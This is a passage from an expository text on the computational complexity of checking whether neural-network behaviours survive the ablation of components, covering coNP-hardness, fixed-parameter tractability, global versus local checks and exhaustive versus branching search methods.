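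Barceló and colleagues also study whether fixing certain inputs at their current values guarantees the same output for every setting of the remaining inputs. For MLPs, this problem is coNP-complete, like checking robustness to removals. A single setting of the remaining inputs that changes the output refutes the guarantee, but no comparably short proof is known for confirming it.

### What the theorem implies for trained networks

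The CLIQUE network is artificial, with one input, hand-picked weights and a 0/1 output, and was built only to be hard to check. A reader on the forum LessWrong, who had skimmed the abstract, objected that Adolfi and colleagues had defined their problems so broadly that something in them was bound to be very hard, and doubted that the problems mattered much in practice.

Adolfi and colleagues respond to the objection that their results cover too broad a class of networks. Many of their circuit problems remain hard when they restrict the network or the circuit, for instance by limiting its depth, and when they ask only for approximate answers. They also point out that MLPs are part of transformers, the networks behind current language models. The network in the robustness proof is itself restricted, with at most five layers and a weight of 1 or −1 between any two connected neurons. But trained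 networks may differ from other networks because of regularities in their weights that no limit on depth or size captures, so the objection that they may be easier than the worst case still stands.

The complaint about 0/1 outputs is weaker, and the example supports the doubts of Adolfi and colleagues about graded outputs. Suppose the output neuron is an ordinary ReLU neuron, which outputs its total when that is positive and 0 otherwise. On input 1 the network then outputs 0. Of all the ways to remove up to three neurons, only removing the inhibitors of Ana, Ben and Cleo changes the output, raising it to 1. With any tolerance below 1, the breaking sets are the same as before, so the graded version is just as hard.

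Full access to a network's workings does not remove the difficulty either. A researcher can read every weight of an artificial network and remove any neuron at will, which is impossible with a brain, but the hardness of robustness checking already assumes this access. Someone who knows all the weights of the 18-neuron network still has to find the clique. *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* attributes to researchers in psychology, neuroscience and AI the belief that full access makes up for the difficulty. It argues against this belief and proves that even approximate answers to basic questions about circuits are infeasible to compute.

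If P ≠ NP, no method for checking robustness can be fast, exact and applicable to every network. Any tool must therefore take a very long time on some networks, sometimes return "don't know" or a wrong answer, or work only on certain kinds of network. These limits may not affect the networks people actually use.

Despite the theorem, a particular trained network may have an easy proof of robustness on a given input, because complexity theory describes how running time grows over an endless family of networks. CoNP-completeness also doesn't mean that checking must take exponential time. 3-SAT is the NP-complete problem of assigning true or false to n variables to meet a list of conditions, each on three variables. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that 3-SAT requires exponential time, but a new algorithm has refuted it. Aaronson (2026), in *Podcast about the Topic*, gives the algorithm's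 running time as roughly exp(n/√log n), which grows more slowly than any exponential. This is still far from practical. Taken literally, the formula gives about 10¹⁶⁵ steps for 1,000 variables, compared with about 10³⁰¹ for trying every combination.

Experience with a related problem suggests that trained networks can be easier to check than the worst case. Verification software is designed to prove that no input within a given range produces an unwanted output. This resembles the question about free inputs that Barceló and colleagues prove coNP-complete for MLPs. Hadad and colleagues nevertheless use such software to certify circuits in trained image classifiers. For ReLU networks, the software can in principle decide the question exactly, but in practice it often computes bounds on the output, which is faster but less precise. Barceló and colleagues regard their worst-case focus as a limitation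 and recommend looking for features of a model that predict more precisely how hard it is to interpret in practice.

The CLIQUE network is a somewhat plausible model of what can go wrong, because language models have backup heads, so the effect of removing one component can depend on which others are already missing. But nobody has shown that training produces anything like a hidden clique, in which dozens of components each seem irrelevant until exactly the right group is removed. A designer who wanted to hide a breaking set might build a hidden clique on purpose, but worst-case hardness would not guarantee that it stayed hidden, because some instances of CLIQUE are easy. The designer would need a way to produce reliably hard instances, as cryptographers do for codes.

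For small removals, the number of tests may matter more than the theorem. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so there are 497,784 ways to remove up to three of them. At 1,000 runs a second, testing every such removal on one input takes just over eight minutes. There are about 8 × 10¹⁴ ways to remove ten heads, and testing them all would take about 24,000 years at the same speed.

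## Which restrictions make checking feasible

Testing every set of up to three attention heads in GPT-2 small takes minutes, but testing every set of ten takes thousands of years, so the time a check takes depends on more than the network's size. Parameterized complexity is the study of whether this rapid growth in running time can be confined to one or a few numbers that a researcher can keep small. Adolfi and colleagues consider nine such numbers: the network's depth, the width of its widest layer, its total number of neurons, its numbers of input and output neurons, its largest weight, its largest bias, the level k and the number of candidates |H|.

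### Shallow networks with small weights

Keeping six of these numbers small doesn't make checking feasible, even if all six are small together: the depth, the numbers of input and output neurons, the largest weight, the largest bias, and k. The CLIQUE network from the previous section has five layers, one input neuron, one output neuron and no weight larger than 1, however many people are on the record. The output neuron's bias has size k(k−1)/2 − 1, so it depends only on k. If we search a record of a million people for ten who all know each other, k is 10 and the bias is −44. A method that was fast whenever the six numbers were small would therefore find the ten people quickly, if they exist.

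Adolfi and colleagues conclude that checking robustness is coW[1]-hard with respect to these six numbers together. If a fixed-parameter algorithm for this problem existed, swapping its "yes" and "no" answers would give one for CLIQUE, and FPT would equal W[1]. The result also covers every smaller combination of the six, because lifting a restriction can't make the problem easier.

As the record grows, the CLIQUE network gets wider but not deeper. Its second layer has two neurons per person and its fourth has one per acquaintance. The theorems in the paper don't settle what happens in networks that are narrow but deep, but a short argument using SUBSET SUM shows that limiting width alone isn't enough to make checking feasible. SUBSET SUM is the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some of the numbers on a list add up to a given target.

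For the list 3, 5, 8 and 13 and the target 11, a network can be built with one layer of three neurons per number. One neuron carries a running total, one always outputs 1, and one is a removable "item" neuron that also outputs 1. The next layer's running total adds the item neuron's output, weighted by the item's number. At the end, one neuron computes how far the total exceeds 11, another how far it falls short, and the output neuron turns on only if both are zero. With all the items present, the total is 29 and the output is 0. Removing the items for 5 and 13 leaves 3 + 8 = 11, and the output changes to 1. If H is the set of item neurons and k = |H|, the network is robust exactly when no part of the list adds up to the target. The network never needs more than three neurons in a layer, so checking is coNP-hard even at width 3.

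Limiting the total number of neurons makes the problem tractable, and so does limiting both width and depth, because a network with at most w neurons in each of d layers has at most w × d neurons in all. But researchers studying a trained model can't choose its size, while they can choose the remaining number, |H|. Adolfi and colleagues prove that checking robustness on one input is fixed-parameter tractable with respect to |H|. They derive the other two results from the fact that H can't be larger than the network.

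### Trying every subset of the candidates

The method that proves this is a plain search:

1. Run the network on the input and record its output.
2. Take the subsets of H that have between 1 and k members, starting with the smallest.
3. Ablate the components in the subset. If no path from an input neuron to an output neuron remains, skip this subset.
4. Run the ablated network on the same input. If the output differs from the recorded one, stop and answer "no". The subset is a breaking set.
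5. If no subset changes the output, answer "yes".

Testing the smallest subsets first ensures that the first breaking set found is also a smallest one, though a correct answer doesn't require this order. With k set to |H|, the search therefore also finds the largest robustness level, which is one less than the size of that set.

The number of ablated networks to run is at most

C(|H|, 1) + C(|H|, 2) + … + C(|H|, k),

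where C(|H|, i) is the number of ways to choose i components from H. Even when k = |H|, this sum is only 2^|H| − 1, so with the original run there are at most 2^|H| runs in all. Each takes polynomial time, which gives the form that fixed-parameter tractability requires.

Adolfi and colleagues use a looser bound of k × |H|^k subsets. For 26 candidates and k = 5, the bound is about 59 million, while the actual number is 83,681. For k = 26, the bound is about 10³⁸, while the actual number is about 67 million. The difference doesn't affect the theorem, because any computable function of |H| is enough, but the exact sum is more useful for planning an experiment.

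The following table gives the number of subsets for some candidate sets and the time a complete search would take at 1,000 runs a second.

| Candidates | Largest removal | Subsets to test | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 5 | 83,681 | 84 seconds |
| 26 | 26 | about 67 million | 19 hours |
| 40 | 5 | 760,098 | 13 minutes |
| 40 | 40 | about 1.1 trillion | 35 years |
| 144 | 3 | 497,784 | 8 minutes |
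| 144 | 5 | about 499 million | 6 days |
| 144 | 144 | about 2 × 10⁴³ | 7 × 10³² years |

Of the 499 million subsets in the row for 144 candidates and k = 5, about 481 million have exactly five members. Going from triples to sets of five multiplies the work by about a thousand.

Each extra candidate doubles the time needed to search all subsets. The runs don't depend on one another, so a laboratory can divide them among many machines, but a thousand machines allow only ten more candidates in the same time. These times are also for a single input. The search can stop early if it finds a removal that breaks the behaviour, but confirming that the behaviour survives requires testing every subset.

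With k fixed at 3, the computation grows as the cube of |H|, so checking small removals is feasible even for quite large candidate sets. The exponent rises with k, as it does for CLIQUE, so this is consistent with the hardness result for small k.

### Choosing the candidates

A "yes" answer covers only removals that lie entirely inside H. In the 18-neuron CLIQUE network, let H contain the inhibitors of Ana, Cleo and Dan. None of the seven possible removals changes the verdict, so the network is 3-robust relative to H. Adding Ben's inhibitor to H makes the network no longer 3-robust, because removing it together with Ana's and Cleo's changes the verdict. A "no" answer remains correct when H is enlarged.

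Restricting the search to H can leave most removals untested. If H contains 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads and k is 3, the search covers 2,951 of the 497,784 possible removals, about 0.6%. It misses every set that combines a head in H with one outside it. A "yes" also applies only to the inputs tested, and checking every possible input requires a further restriction.

Sometimes the research question determines H. If a researcher suspects that certain heads can stand in for one another, those heads are the natural choice. Adolfi and colleagues also connect robustness with the concern that methods for finding circuits may leave out components that affect the behaviour. Testing for this means putting the omitted components in H, and there are usually many of them. If a circuit contains 26 of the 144 heads, the other 118 give 273,937 removals of up to three heads, which take under five minutes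 to test, but testing all 2^118 subsets is infeasible.

Some components can be left out of H without affecting the answer. A neuron whose connections to the next layer all have weight zero, like C in the OR network, can't change any output. In an MLP, ablating a neuron in the first hidden layer also has no effect if the neuron outputs zero on the given input and the input neurons aren't candidates. Nothing in H can change what such a neuron receives, so it outputs zero whether or not it is ablated.

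Excluding every neuron that outputs zero from the candidates for removal would be a mistake, because removing one neuron can activate another. Suppose that neuron A outputs 1, that a later neuron B computes max(0, x − A), and that the verdict is 1 if A + B is positive. On x = 1, B outputs 0. Removing A makes B output 1, so the verdict survives, but removing both neurons changes it. A candidate set without B would miss the breaking set {A, B}, which is the kind of redundancy that a robustness check is meant to measure.

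Ranking components by the effect of removing each one alone has a similar weakness. In the CLIQUE network, such a ranking doesn't help in choosing neurons. In a trained network it may well help, but a "yes" for a set chosen this way depends on assuming that it does, as well as on the search.

One can also split a large set into blocks and test every combination within each block. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so testing every set of heads within a single layer takes 12 × 4,095 = 49,140 runs, or under a minute. But this covers only 792 of the 10,296 pairs of heads. Removing a head can affect only heads in later layers, so no single-layer block contains both a head and the backup that responds to its removal. It is therefore more useful to group heads by suspected interaction than by layer.

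Treating a whole attention head or layer as one candidate also makes |H| smaller, but the check then covers only coarser removals. A behaviour that survives the removal of whole heads may not survive the removal of parts of them, because parts that cancel each other can matter separately even when the whole head doesn't.

### Whether any method can beat 2^|H|

Fixed-parameter tractability guarantees only that the exponential growth in running time is confined to some function of |H|. A smaller function would make it feasible to check larger candidate sets. For VERTEX COVER, for example, the simple branching method takes up to 2^k steps, but Chen, Chor and colleagues, in *Tight Lower Bounds for Certain Parameterized NP-Hard Problems*, cite an algorithm whose exponential part is only 1.285^k. At k = 100, that is about 8 × 10¹⁰ instead of 10³⁰.

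Adolfi and colleagues don't say whether a similar improvement is possible for robustness. The answer can be derived from known results about logic, because removable neurons can act as switches. Take three true-or-false variables p, q and r, and three conditions:

- p or q is true;
- p is false or r is true;
- r is false.

Each variable has a switch neuron that outputs 1, and removing that neuron represents making the variable false. Each condition has a neuron that outputs 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds. For the conditions "p or q", "if p then r" and "not r", these neurons compute max(0, 1 − p − q), max(0, p − r) and max(0, r). The output neuron's total is 1 minus the number of failed conditions, so the verdict is 1 only if all of them hold. One more neuron, outside H, keeps a path open if every switch is removed.

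With all three switches present, r is true, so the third condition fails and the verdict is 0. Of the seven possible removals, only removing the switches for p and r together changes the verdict to 1. This removal corresponds to the only assignment that meets all three conditions, in which q is true and p and r are false.

The same construction works for any list of such conditions and, with more layers, for any Boolean circuit. A Boolean circuit is made of AND, OR and NOT gates and is unrelated to the circuits studied in interpretability. A single run shows whether the all-true assignment makes the Boolean circuit output 1. If it doesn't, the network is robust relative to its switches at k = |H| exactly when no assignment makes the Boolean circuit output 1. Checking robustness therefore includes deciding whether a Boolean circuit with |H| variables is unsatisfiable.

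If some method could check robustness in time 2^o(|H|) multiplied by a polynomial in the size of the network, where o(|H|) means that the exponent falls below every fixed fraction of |H| as |H| grows, then it could also be used to decide the satisfiability of Boolean circuits with n variables in time 2^o(n), again multiplied by a polynomial. Flum and Grohe, in *Parameterized Complexity and Subexponential Time*, present a theorem that such a satisfiability algorithm exists exactly when FPT = W[P]. The defining problem of W[P] asks whether a Boolean circuit outputs 1 for some assignment with exactly k true variables. Because W[P] contains W[1], a 2^o(|H|) check would also make FPT equal to W[1]. Flum and Grohe don't discuss neural networks, and the application to robustness rests on the switch construction.

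The connection with W[1] can also be seen in a search for ten mutual acquaintances among 1,024 people. Ten switches can encode one person's number in binary, so 100 switches can encode a list of ten people. The rest of the network checks that the ten people are different and all know each other. Trying all 2¹⁰⁰ settings of the switches is the same as trying all 1,024¹⁰ lists of ten people. With |H| = 100, a method that took only 2^(|H|/10) steps would take 2¹⁰ = 1,024 steps, the same as the number of people.

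Choosing k people from n generally takes about k × log₂ n switches, and 2^(|H|/k) is then equal to n. Once |H| passes some cutoff, a 2^o(|H|) method would be at least this fast, so the exponential part of its running time would be at most n. Below the cutoff, a function of k alone limits the running time. Together the two cases give a fixed-parameter algorithm for CLIQUE. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, works through this kind of calculation. The argument requires the cutoff to be computable from k, and Flum and Grohe build the same requirement into their definition of 2^o(n).

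The network of switches and conditions has only four layers, with one input neuron and one output neuron, so limiting the depth doesn't remove this barrier. Assuming monotonicity can remove it, since the switch network is not monotone in general and a monotone behaviour needs only a single run at k = |H|. Methods that improve on trying every subset need an extra assumption of this kind.

The argument doesn't rule out a smaller base, such as 1.5^|H|. For 40 candidates, that would mean about 11 million steps instead of 1.1 trillion. Some networks allow a smaller base. For the narrow SUBSET SUM network, listing the totals that each half of the items can produce and looking for a matching pair takes roughly 2^(|H|/2) steps. For networks in general, any base below 2 would disprove a conjecture that Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) describe in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*. Under this conjecture,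 no algorithm can test n-variable lists of conditions of unlimited length in time 2^((1−ε)n), times a polynomial in the number of conditions, for any fixed ε above zero. The conjecture is still open, but the corresponding one for conditions of limited length turned out to be false in October 2026, which is a reason to be less confident in this one than in FPT ≠ W[1].

### After the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

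The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c above zero. OpenAI's algorithm refutes it, and works for any fixed limit on the number of variables in a condition. Computational Complexity gives the exponent as a constant times n × log log n / √log n, which shrinks relative to n as n grows. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an independent refutation, and an internal Claude model found the core of it without human input. A month later, Cook reported a simpler refutation in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026).

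Robustness checking is coNP-complete whether or not the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds, but the hypothesis's refutation removes a more precise statement about CLIQUE. If the hypothesis had been true, no algorithm could have found a clique of size k in time f(k) × n^o(k), so the exponent of n would have had to grow in proportion to k. The CLIQUE network has one inhibitor per person, so with the inhibitors as H, the hypothesis also ruled out checking robustness in time f(k) × |H|^o(k). For example, it ruled out an algorithm taking about |H|^√k steps, which at k = 25 would need |H|⁵ steps instead of |H|²⁵.

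For robustness, a slightly weaker form of the lost bound can be recovered from FPT ≠ W[1] alone. HITTING SET extends VERTEX COVER from pairs to groups of any size: given a list of groups, are there k people who include at least one member of every group? Chen and colleagues prove that no algorithm solves it in time n^o(k), times a polynomial in the length of the list, unless FPT = W[1]. The problem translates into a network much like one that Adolfi and colleagues use in another of their proofs:

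- Each person has a removable neuron that outputs 1.
- Each group has a neuron that outputs 1 only while all its members are present.
- The output neuron turns on only when every group neuron is off.

Removing k people then changes the verdict exactly when they include someone from every group. If H is the set of people, a check that took |H|^o(k) steps, times a polynomial in the size of the network, would contradict the bound that Chen and colleagues prove. So unless FPT = W[1], the exponent in any general method must grow at least in proportion to k. This holds even though removing more of H from this network can never undo a change in the verdict.

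Most of the theoretical case against faster checking therefore depends on whether FPT and W[1] differ. If they were equal, 3-SAT would have a 2^o(n) algorithm. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, no such algorithm exists, and while theorists found that plausible, they had a strong reason to believe that the classes differ. The algorithm now exists, which removes that reason but doesn't show that the classes are equal. Flum and Grohe show that they would be equal if a 2^o(n) algorithm existed for lists with conditions of unlimited length, but the new algorithms require a fixed limit. The binary encoding of CLIQUE exceeds any such limit, because excluding two people who don't know each other takes a condition on all the switches that encode both their numbers. That is 20 switches for 1,024 people and more for a longer record.

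Researchers have responded by looking for other assumptions on which to base lower bounds. Molter starts from FPT ≠ W[1] and recovers many of the bounds that used to rest on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Brunner and colleagues return to the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, a weaker claim about how fast satisfiability can be decided, which the new algorithms don't contradict. Molter also discusses the hypothesis that, given k rows of k people, no algorithm can find one person from each row, all acquainted with each other, in time 2^o(k log k). This hypothesis would imply FPT ≠ W[1] and restore the lost bound for CLIQUE. But it is also unproved, and the events of October give some reason for caution about all of these assumptions.

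Proving that FPT and W[1] differ would be at least as hard as proving that P ≠ NP, because if P equalled NP, CLIQUE would have a polynomial-time algorithm and the two classes would coincide. In December 2026, Computational Complexity advised readers not to expect AI to settle P versus NP soon. For now, the main evidence that FPT and W[1] differ is that nobody has found a fixed-parameter algorithm for CLIQUE or any other W[1]-hard problem.

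The new algorithms are also of little direct use for checking a network. The whole network can be translated into a 3-SAT formula, but the formula needs variables for the neurons as well as the candidates. A CLIQUE network for 1,000 people and 20,000 acquaintances has 1,000 inhibitors to test and 23,002 neurons to describe. Computational Complexity points out that the same growth in variables prevents a speedup for SUBSET SUM or the travelling salesman problem.

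Even for 3-SAT itself, OpenAI's algorithm is no faster than exhaustive search on any formula that a computer could store. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, used the settings in OpenAI's paper to calculate that the main version tries every combination of values unless the formula has at least 2^(10¹⁰) variables. For the faster version in an appendix, the threshold is 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. On a formula with 1,000 variables, the algorithm would try all 10³⁰¹ combinations. Aaronson's rough formula gives 10¹⁶⁵ steps, but it applies only to much larger inputs. A different algorithm could have a lower threshold.

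## Checking every possible input

A behaviour that survives every small removal on one input may fail on another, so global k-robustness requires it to survive on all 2ⁿ settings of a network's n input neurons. Adolfi and colleagues prove that checking this is coNP-hard and that the problem is in Π₂ᵖ, on the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. They also prove that it is fixed-parameter tractable when |H| and n are both small.

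The problem is hard even when a network has only two possible inputs. The hardness proof reuses the CLIQUE network, which has a single input neuron. On input 0 none of its neurons turns on, and no removal can change that, so the output is always 0. The network's global level is therefore its level on input 1, which is hard to find. Adolfi and colleagues get the same effect by giving the input neuron a weight of 0 and a bias of 1, so that it outputs 1 on either input.

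### Trying every input

The fixed-parameter algorithm repeats the local search for each input. The number of runs is at most

2ⁿ × (1 + C(|H|, 1) + … + C(|H|, k)),

which is never more than 2^(n + |H|).

For 26 candidates and k = 5, the search on one input takes 84 seconds. A global search, which covers every possible input, takes about a day if each input has ten bits, nearly three years if it has 20, and about 2,800 years if it has 30. A black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 bits, which gives about 10²³⁶ possible images.

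Language models also have too many possible inputs to check. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words and word fragments, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible texts that are ten items long. An experimenter can instead test every sentence that fits a template. For example, replacing Ann and Tom in "After Ann and Tom had lunch, Tom gave a book to" with two different names from a list of 100 gives 9,900 sentences. Testing every removal of up to three of GPT-2 small's attention heads on all of them would take 57 days at 1,000 runs a second. If the behaviour survived every removal, that would still establish robustness only for those sentences and removals.

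### One removal and one input refute robustness

Questions in Π₂ᵖ have the form "for every A, is there a B such that …?" The definition of global robustness is simpler because "for every removal" and "for every input" combine into a single "for every". The equality must hold for every pair of a removal and an input.

Global robustness therefore fails if removing some set of components changes the output on even one input. In the XOR network, removing v₂ changes the output on x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0. Given the components and the input, two runs of the network are enough to confirm the change, so the problem is in coNP, like the local one. It is also coNP-hard, which makes it coNP-complete. Adolfi and colleagues do not state this result, but it follows directly from their definition. They place the problem in Π₂ᵖ, which is correct because Π₂ᵖ contains coNP, but leaves open whether the global problem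 is harder than the local one.

Sufficient circuits are different because the global problem is to decide whether a single small circuit is sufficient for every input. Adolfi and colleagues prove that this problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, while the local version, which concerns only one given input, is NP-complete.

Their proof starts from a problem about logical formulas that are always true, such as "p, or q, or not p". The terms "p" and "not p" are enough to keep this formula always true, but "p" and "q" are not, because both can be false. Deciding whether some k terms are enough is Σ₂ᵖ-complete when each term can combine three variables. Adolfi and colleagues build a network with a pair of neurons for each term, plus a neuron that forces any sufficient circuit to keep everything else. The only remaining choice is which terms to keep, so a small sufficient circuit exists exactly when some k terms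 are enough.

The same contrast appears in questions about inputs. As described earlier, checking whether given input values guarantee an MLP's output is coNP-complete. Barceló and colleagues prove that finding a small set of such values is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, because the problem is then to determine whether there is a small set that guarantees the output for every setting of the other inputs.

### A single candidate can be hard to check

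For one input, a small candidate set makes checking feasible however large the network is. Adolfi and colleagues write in their main text that this is also true when checking every possible input, but they mark that case as open in their summary table, and the theorem in their appendix also requires the number of inputs to be small. A short reduction, not in their paper, settles the question.

Take the three conditions from the previous section: "p or q", "if p then r" and "not r". This time p, q and r are the network's inputs. The rest of the network is as follows:

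- Each condition has the same kind of neuron as before, with output 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds.
- A neuron h has bias 1 and a weight of −1 from each condition neuron, so it outputs 1 only if every condition holds.
- A neuron g has bias 0 and a weight of −1 from one condition neuron. That neuron's output is never negative, so g always outputs 0.
- The output neuron has bias −½ and a weight of 1 from both h and g.

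The verdict is 1 when h outputs 1 and 0 otherwise. The bias of −½ means the total is never exactly zero, so both versions of the step rule give the same output.

Let H contain only h. Removing h leaves a path from input to output through g, so the removal counts. With h removed, the verdict is always 0, so it changes on exactly those inputs that meet all the conditions. In the example, p = 0, q = 1, r = 0 is the only one of the eight inputs that does.

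The construction works for any list of conditions, so the network is globally 1-robust relative to {h} exactly when no assignment meets the whole list. Deciding this is coNP-complete even if each condition involves only three variables. Checking global robustness is therefore coNP-hard even with a single candidate, k = 1, four layers and small weights. If P ≠ NP, no algorithm is fast at |H| = 1, so none is fast whenever |H| is small. The claim in the main text then fails, and the theorem in the appendix needs its extra assumption.

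The reduction also shows that testing a sample of inputs can prove little. If a list of conditions on 100 variables has exactly one solution, h matters on one input in about 10³⁰. A test on a billion random inputs would almost certainly detect no effect from removing h.

Estimating the global level is just as hard. Suppose we add 999 more neurons like g to the network and put them in H together with h. If some assignment meets all the conditions, removing h alone changes the output, and the level is 0. If none does, nothing in H affects any output, and the level is 1,000. Any estimate accurate enough to distinguish 0 from 1,000 would therefore show whether such an assignment exists. So unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee even a very rough estimate. Adolfi and colleagues rule out only estimates within a fixed margin. For a single input, level 0 is easy to distinguish from any higher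 level by removing the candidates one at a time.

The factor of 2ⁿ in the algorithm's running time is also hard to improve. When h is the only candidate, reducing the base to 1.9, or to any other fixed number below 2, would contradict the conjecture about lists of conditions of unlimited length that Brunner and colleagues describe.

### How local and global checks differ

Adolfi and colleagues prove that sufficient circuits are harder to find globally than locally, and they conjecture that the same difference holds for other questions about circuits. They suggest that this difference partly explains "interpretability illusions", in which a circuit seems faithful on a test set but does not match the network on other inputs.

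If "harder" means belonging to a higher complexity class, robustness is a counterexample, since both versions are coNP-complete. The difference appears only when some feature of the problem is small:

| What is small | One input | Every 0/1 input |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| k | Polynomial for each fixed k, but coW[1]-hard | coNP-complete at k = 1 |
| \|H\| | FPT | coNP-complete at \|H\| = 1 |
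| Number of input neurons | coNP-complete with one | coNP-complete with one |
| \|H\| and number of input neurons | FPT | FPT |

The conjecture may still be right for other problems. For example, finding a set of components whose removal changes the output on *every* input has the form "there is … such that for every …". Adolfi and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard and lies in Σ₂ᵖ, so it may be harder than its local version. For necessary circuits, even the local problem has this form, since it asks for a set that overlaps with every sufficient circuit. The complexity class therefore depends on how "there is" and "for every" alternate, and adding "for every input" raises it only in some cases.

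Adolfi and colleagues point out that NP-complete circuit problems can be translated into satisfiability problems, for which good software exists, but that finding globally sufficient circuits cannot. Global robustness can be checked this way, by using the software to look for a removal and an input that together change the output.

### Inputs that can take any real value

Image brightness and most scientific measurements are not limited to 0 and 1, and agreement at 0 and 1 does not guarantee agreement in between. Consider a network with one input x and these neurons:

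- a = max(0, x)
- b = max(0, 2x − 1)
- h = max(0, a − b)

The output neuron's total is h − 0.25, and a second path that always carries 0 keeps the input connected if h is removed. At x = 0 and x = 1, h is 0, so removing it doesn't change the verdict. At x = 0.5, h is 0.5, and removing it changes the verdict from 1 to 0. The same change happens for every x between 0.25 and 0.75.

The infinitely many values of x fall into four intervals. h is 0 when x is below 0 or above 1, equals x between 0 and 0.5, and equals 1 − x between 0.5 and 1. Any ReLU network divides its inputs into regions in this way. Each neuron is either on or off across a whole region, so every total is a linear function of the input there. To compare the network with its ablated version, one can combine the regions of both networks and search each combined region for an input on which they disagree, using linear programming,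 a standard polynomial-time method.

The problem stays in coNP even when inputs are real-valued, because a refutation is still short. It consists of the removed components and a list of which neurons are on in each network. Linear programming can recover an input from these.

However, the number of regions can be very large. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) gives a bound that grows like w^(L × d) for a network with d inputs and L hidden layers of at most w neurons. With two hidden layers of 100 neurons, the bound is about 10⁸ for two inputs and 10⁴⁰ for ten.

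Froese and colleagues also study whether a ReLU network ever produces a positive output. They prove that for networks with L hidden layers this problem is W[L]-hard with respect to the number of inputs. The classes W[2], W[3] and so on contain W[1] and are probably larger. The same construction as before extends the result to robustness. Let f be one of their networks, let h output max(0, f(x)), and let the verdict be 1 when h is positive. Removing h changes some verdict exactly when f is positive for some input.

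With real inputs, the check can be hard even when |H| and the number of inputs are both small. For one candidate and n inputs, 2 × 2ⁿ runs are enough if the inputs are 0/1. If they are real, no algorithm is fixed-parameter tractable in n unless FPT = W[1], even for networks with only two hidden layers. For deep networks, Froese and colleagues prove that finding a positive output is NP-hard with just one real input. Checking the removal of one neuron over one real input is therefore coNP-hard, while the same check over one 0/1 input takes four runs.

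Depth matters so much because layers can fold the number line. Doubling h in the example gives a function that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Applying this function ten times in a row gives 1,024 straight pieces, as many as there are settings of ten 0/1 inputs, although each step needs only a few neurons.

Froese and colleagues also concluded that going through the regions one by one is essentially the best possible method, but they assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis. They translated a version of CLIQUE into a network whose number of inputs grows only in proportion to k, so the lower bound for CLIQUE carried over. The refutation of the hypothesis removes that argument but leaves the W[1]-hardness results intact. The result for a single real input is the most secure because it needs only P ≠ NP, which is not known to imply FPT ≠ W[1], as *On W[1]-Hardness as Evidence for Intractability*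 points out.

### Restricting the inputs to a region

Often the question concerns only inputs near a known one, such as every image whose pixels differ from a given photograph by at most 1%. The check is then a case of neural network verification, which means deciding whether any input in a specified set leads to an unwanted output. Hadad and colleagues compare a network with one of its circuits by joining the two at a shared input layer and treating them as one network. The unwanted output is a difference between the two networks' outputs that exceeds the tolerance δ. The same method can check robustness if the second network is the original without H′, but each removal needs its own query, so 26 candidates and k = 3 require 2,951 queries.

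A small region can make each query much easier, because most neurons stay on or stay off throughout it. If only u neurons in the combined network can switch, there are at most 2^u on/off patterns to check, however many inputs the network has. All 2,951 queries together need at most about three million linear programs when u = 10, but a single query could need about 10³⁰ when u = 100.

Verification software calculates bounds that let it avoid many of these patterns, but the bounds can be too loose. In the one-input example, let x lie between 0.8 and 0.9. Then a is between 0.8 and 0.9, and b is between 0.6 and 0.8. These ranges alone allow a − b to be as high as 0.3, which would turn the output on. But a and b rise together, so a − b equals 1 − x and never exceeds 0.2. The verdict is therefore 0 with or without h, but the simple bounds are too loose to prove it. Splitting the range at 0.85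 tightens them enough, since a − b is then at most 0.25 in the lower half and 0.2 in the upper half. A split produces only two ranges to check when there is one input, but halving the range of each of d inputs produces 2^d, which for a 784-pixel image is again about 10²³⁶.

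## Methods that go beyond trying every subset

An exhaustive search takes about 499 million runs to check whether a behaviour of GPT-2 small survives the removal of any set of up to five attention heads on one input. Faster methods exist, but they assume that the behaviour is monotone, take an unpredictable amount of time, or establish a weaker property than k-robustness.

### A search tree for monotone behaviours

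For a monotone behaviour, a single run with all of H removed settles the case k = |H|. If that removal changes the output, the behaviour may still survive smaller ones, and a search tree can look for a breaking set of at most k components:

1. Run the network without the components removed so far (none, at the start). If the output has changed, they are a breaking set and the search ends.
2. If k components are already missing, give up this branch.
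3. Otherwise, go through the remaining members of H one at a time. Remove each one, and put it back only if the output changes. The members that stay, together with everything outside H, form a sufficient circuit that can't lose any more of H.
4. Restore the components removed in step 3. Then start a new branch from step 1 for each member of the circuit found there, with that member removed as well.

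Step 4 can ignore components outside the circuit. If a removal leaves the whole circuit in place, the behaviour survives by monotonicity, so every breaking set that extends the current removal must include at least one of the circuit's members. If no member of H stayed in step 3, no such breaking set exists and the branch ends.

In the network without negative weights that encodes VERTEX COVER for Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dan, the verdict is 1 as long as two people who know each other both remain. Suppose H is the set of four person neurons and k is 2. Working in alphabetical order, step 3 removes Ana and Ben but has to keep Cleo and Dan. Any breaking set must contain Cleo or Dan, so the search tries removing Cleo and restores the others. Ana and Ben are now the only remaining pair who know each other. Removing Ana changes the verdict, so Ana and Cleo form a breaking set.

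This is the standard branching method for HITTING SET, applied to ablation. If each circuit it finds has at most d members in H, the tree has at most d^k end points. With d = 5 and k = 3, there are at most 5 branches at the first level, 25 at the second and 125 at the third. Only the starting point and the first two levels, at most 31 points, require the pass through H in step 3. For 1,000 candidates, the whole search takes at most about 31,000 runs, compared with 167 million for trying every removal of up to three.

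The saving depends on d. With 144 candidates and d = 26, the bound for k = 3 is about 120,000 runs, about a quarter of the 497,784 that an exhaustive search needs. Chen and colleagues' lower bound for HITTING SET still holds, because it allows groups of any size, so d can be as large as H.

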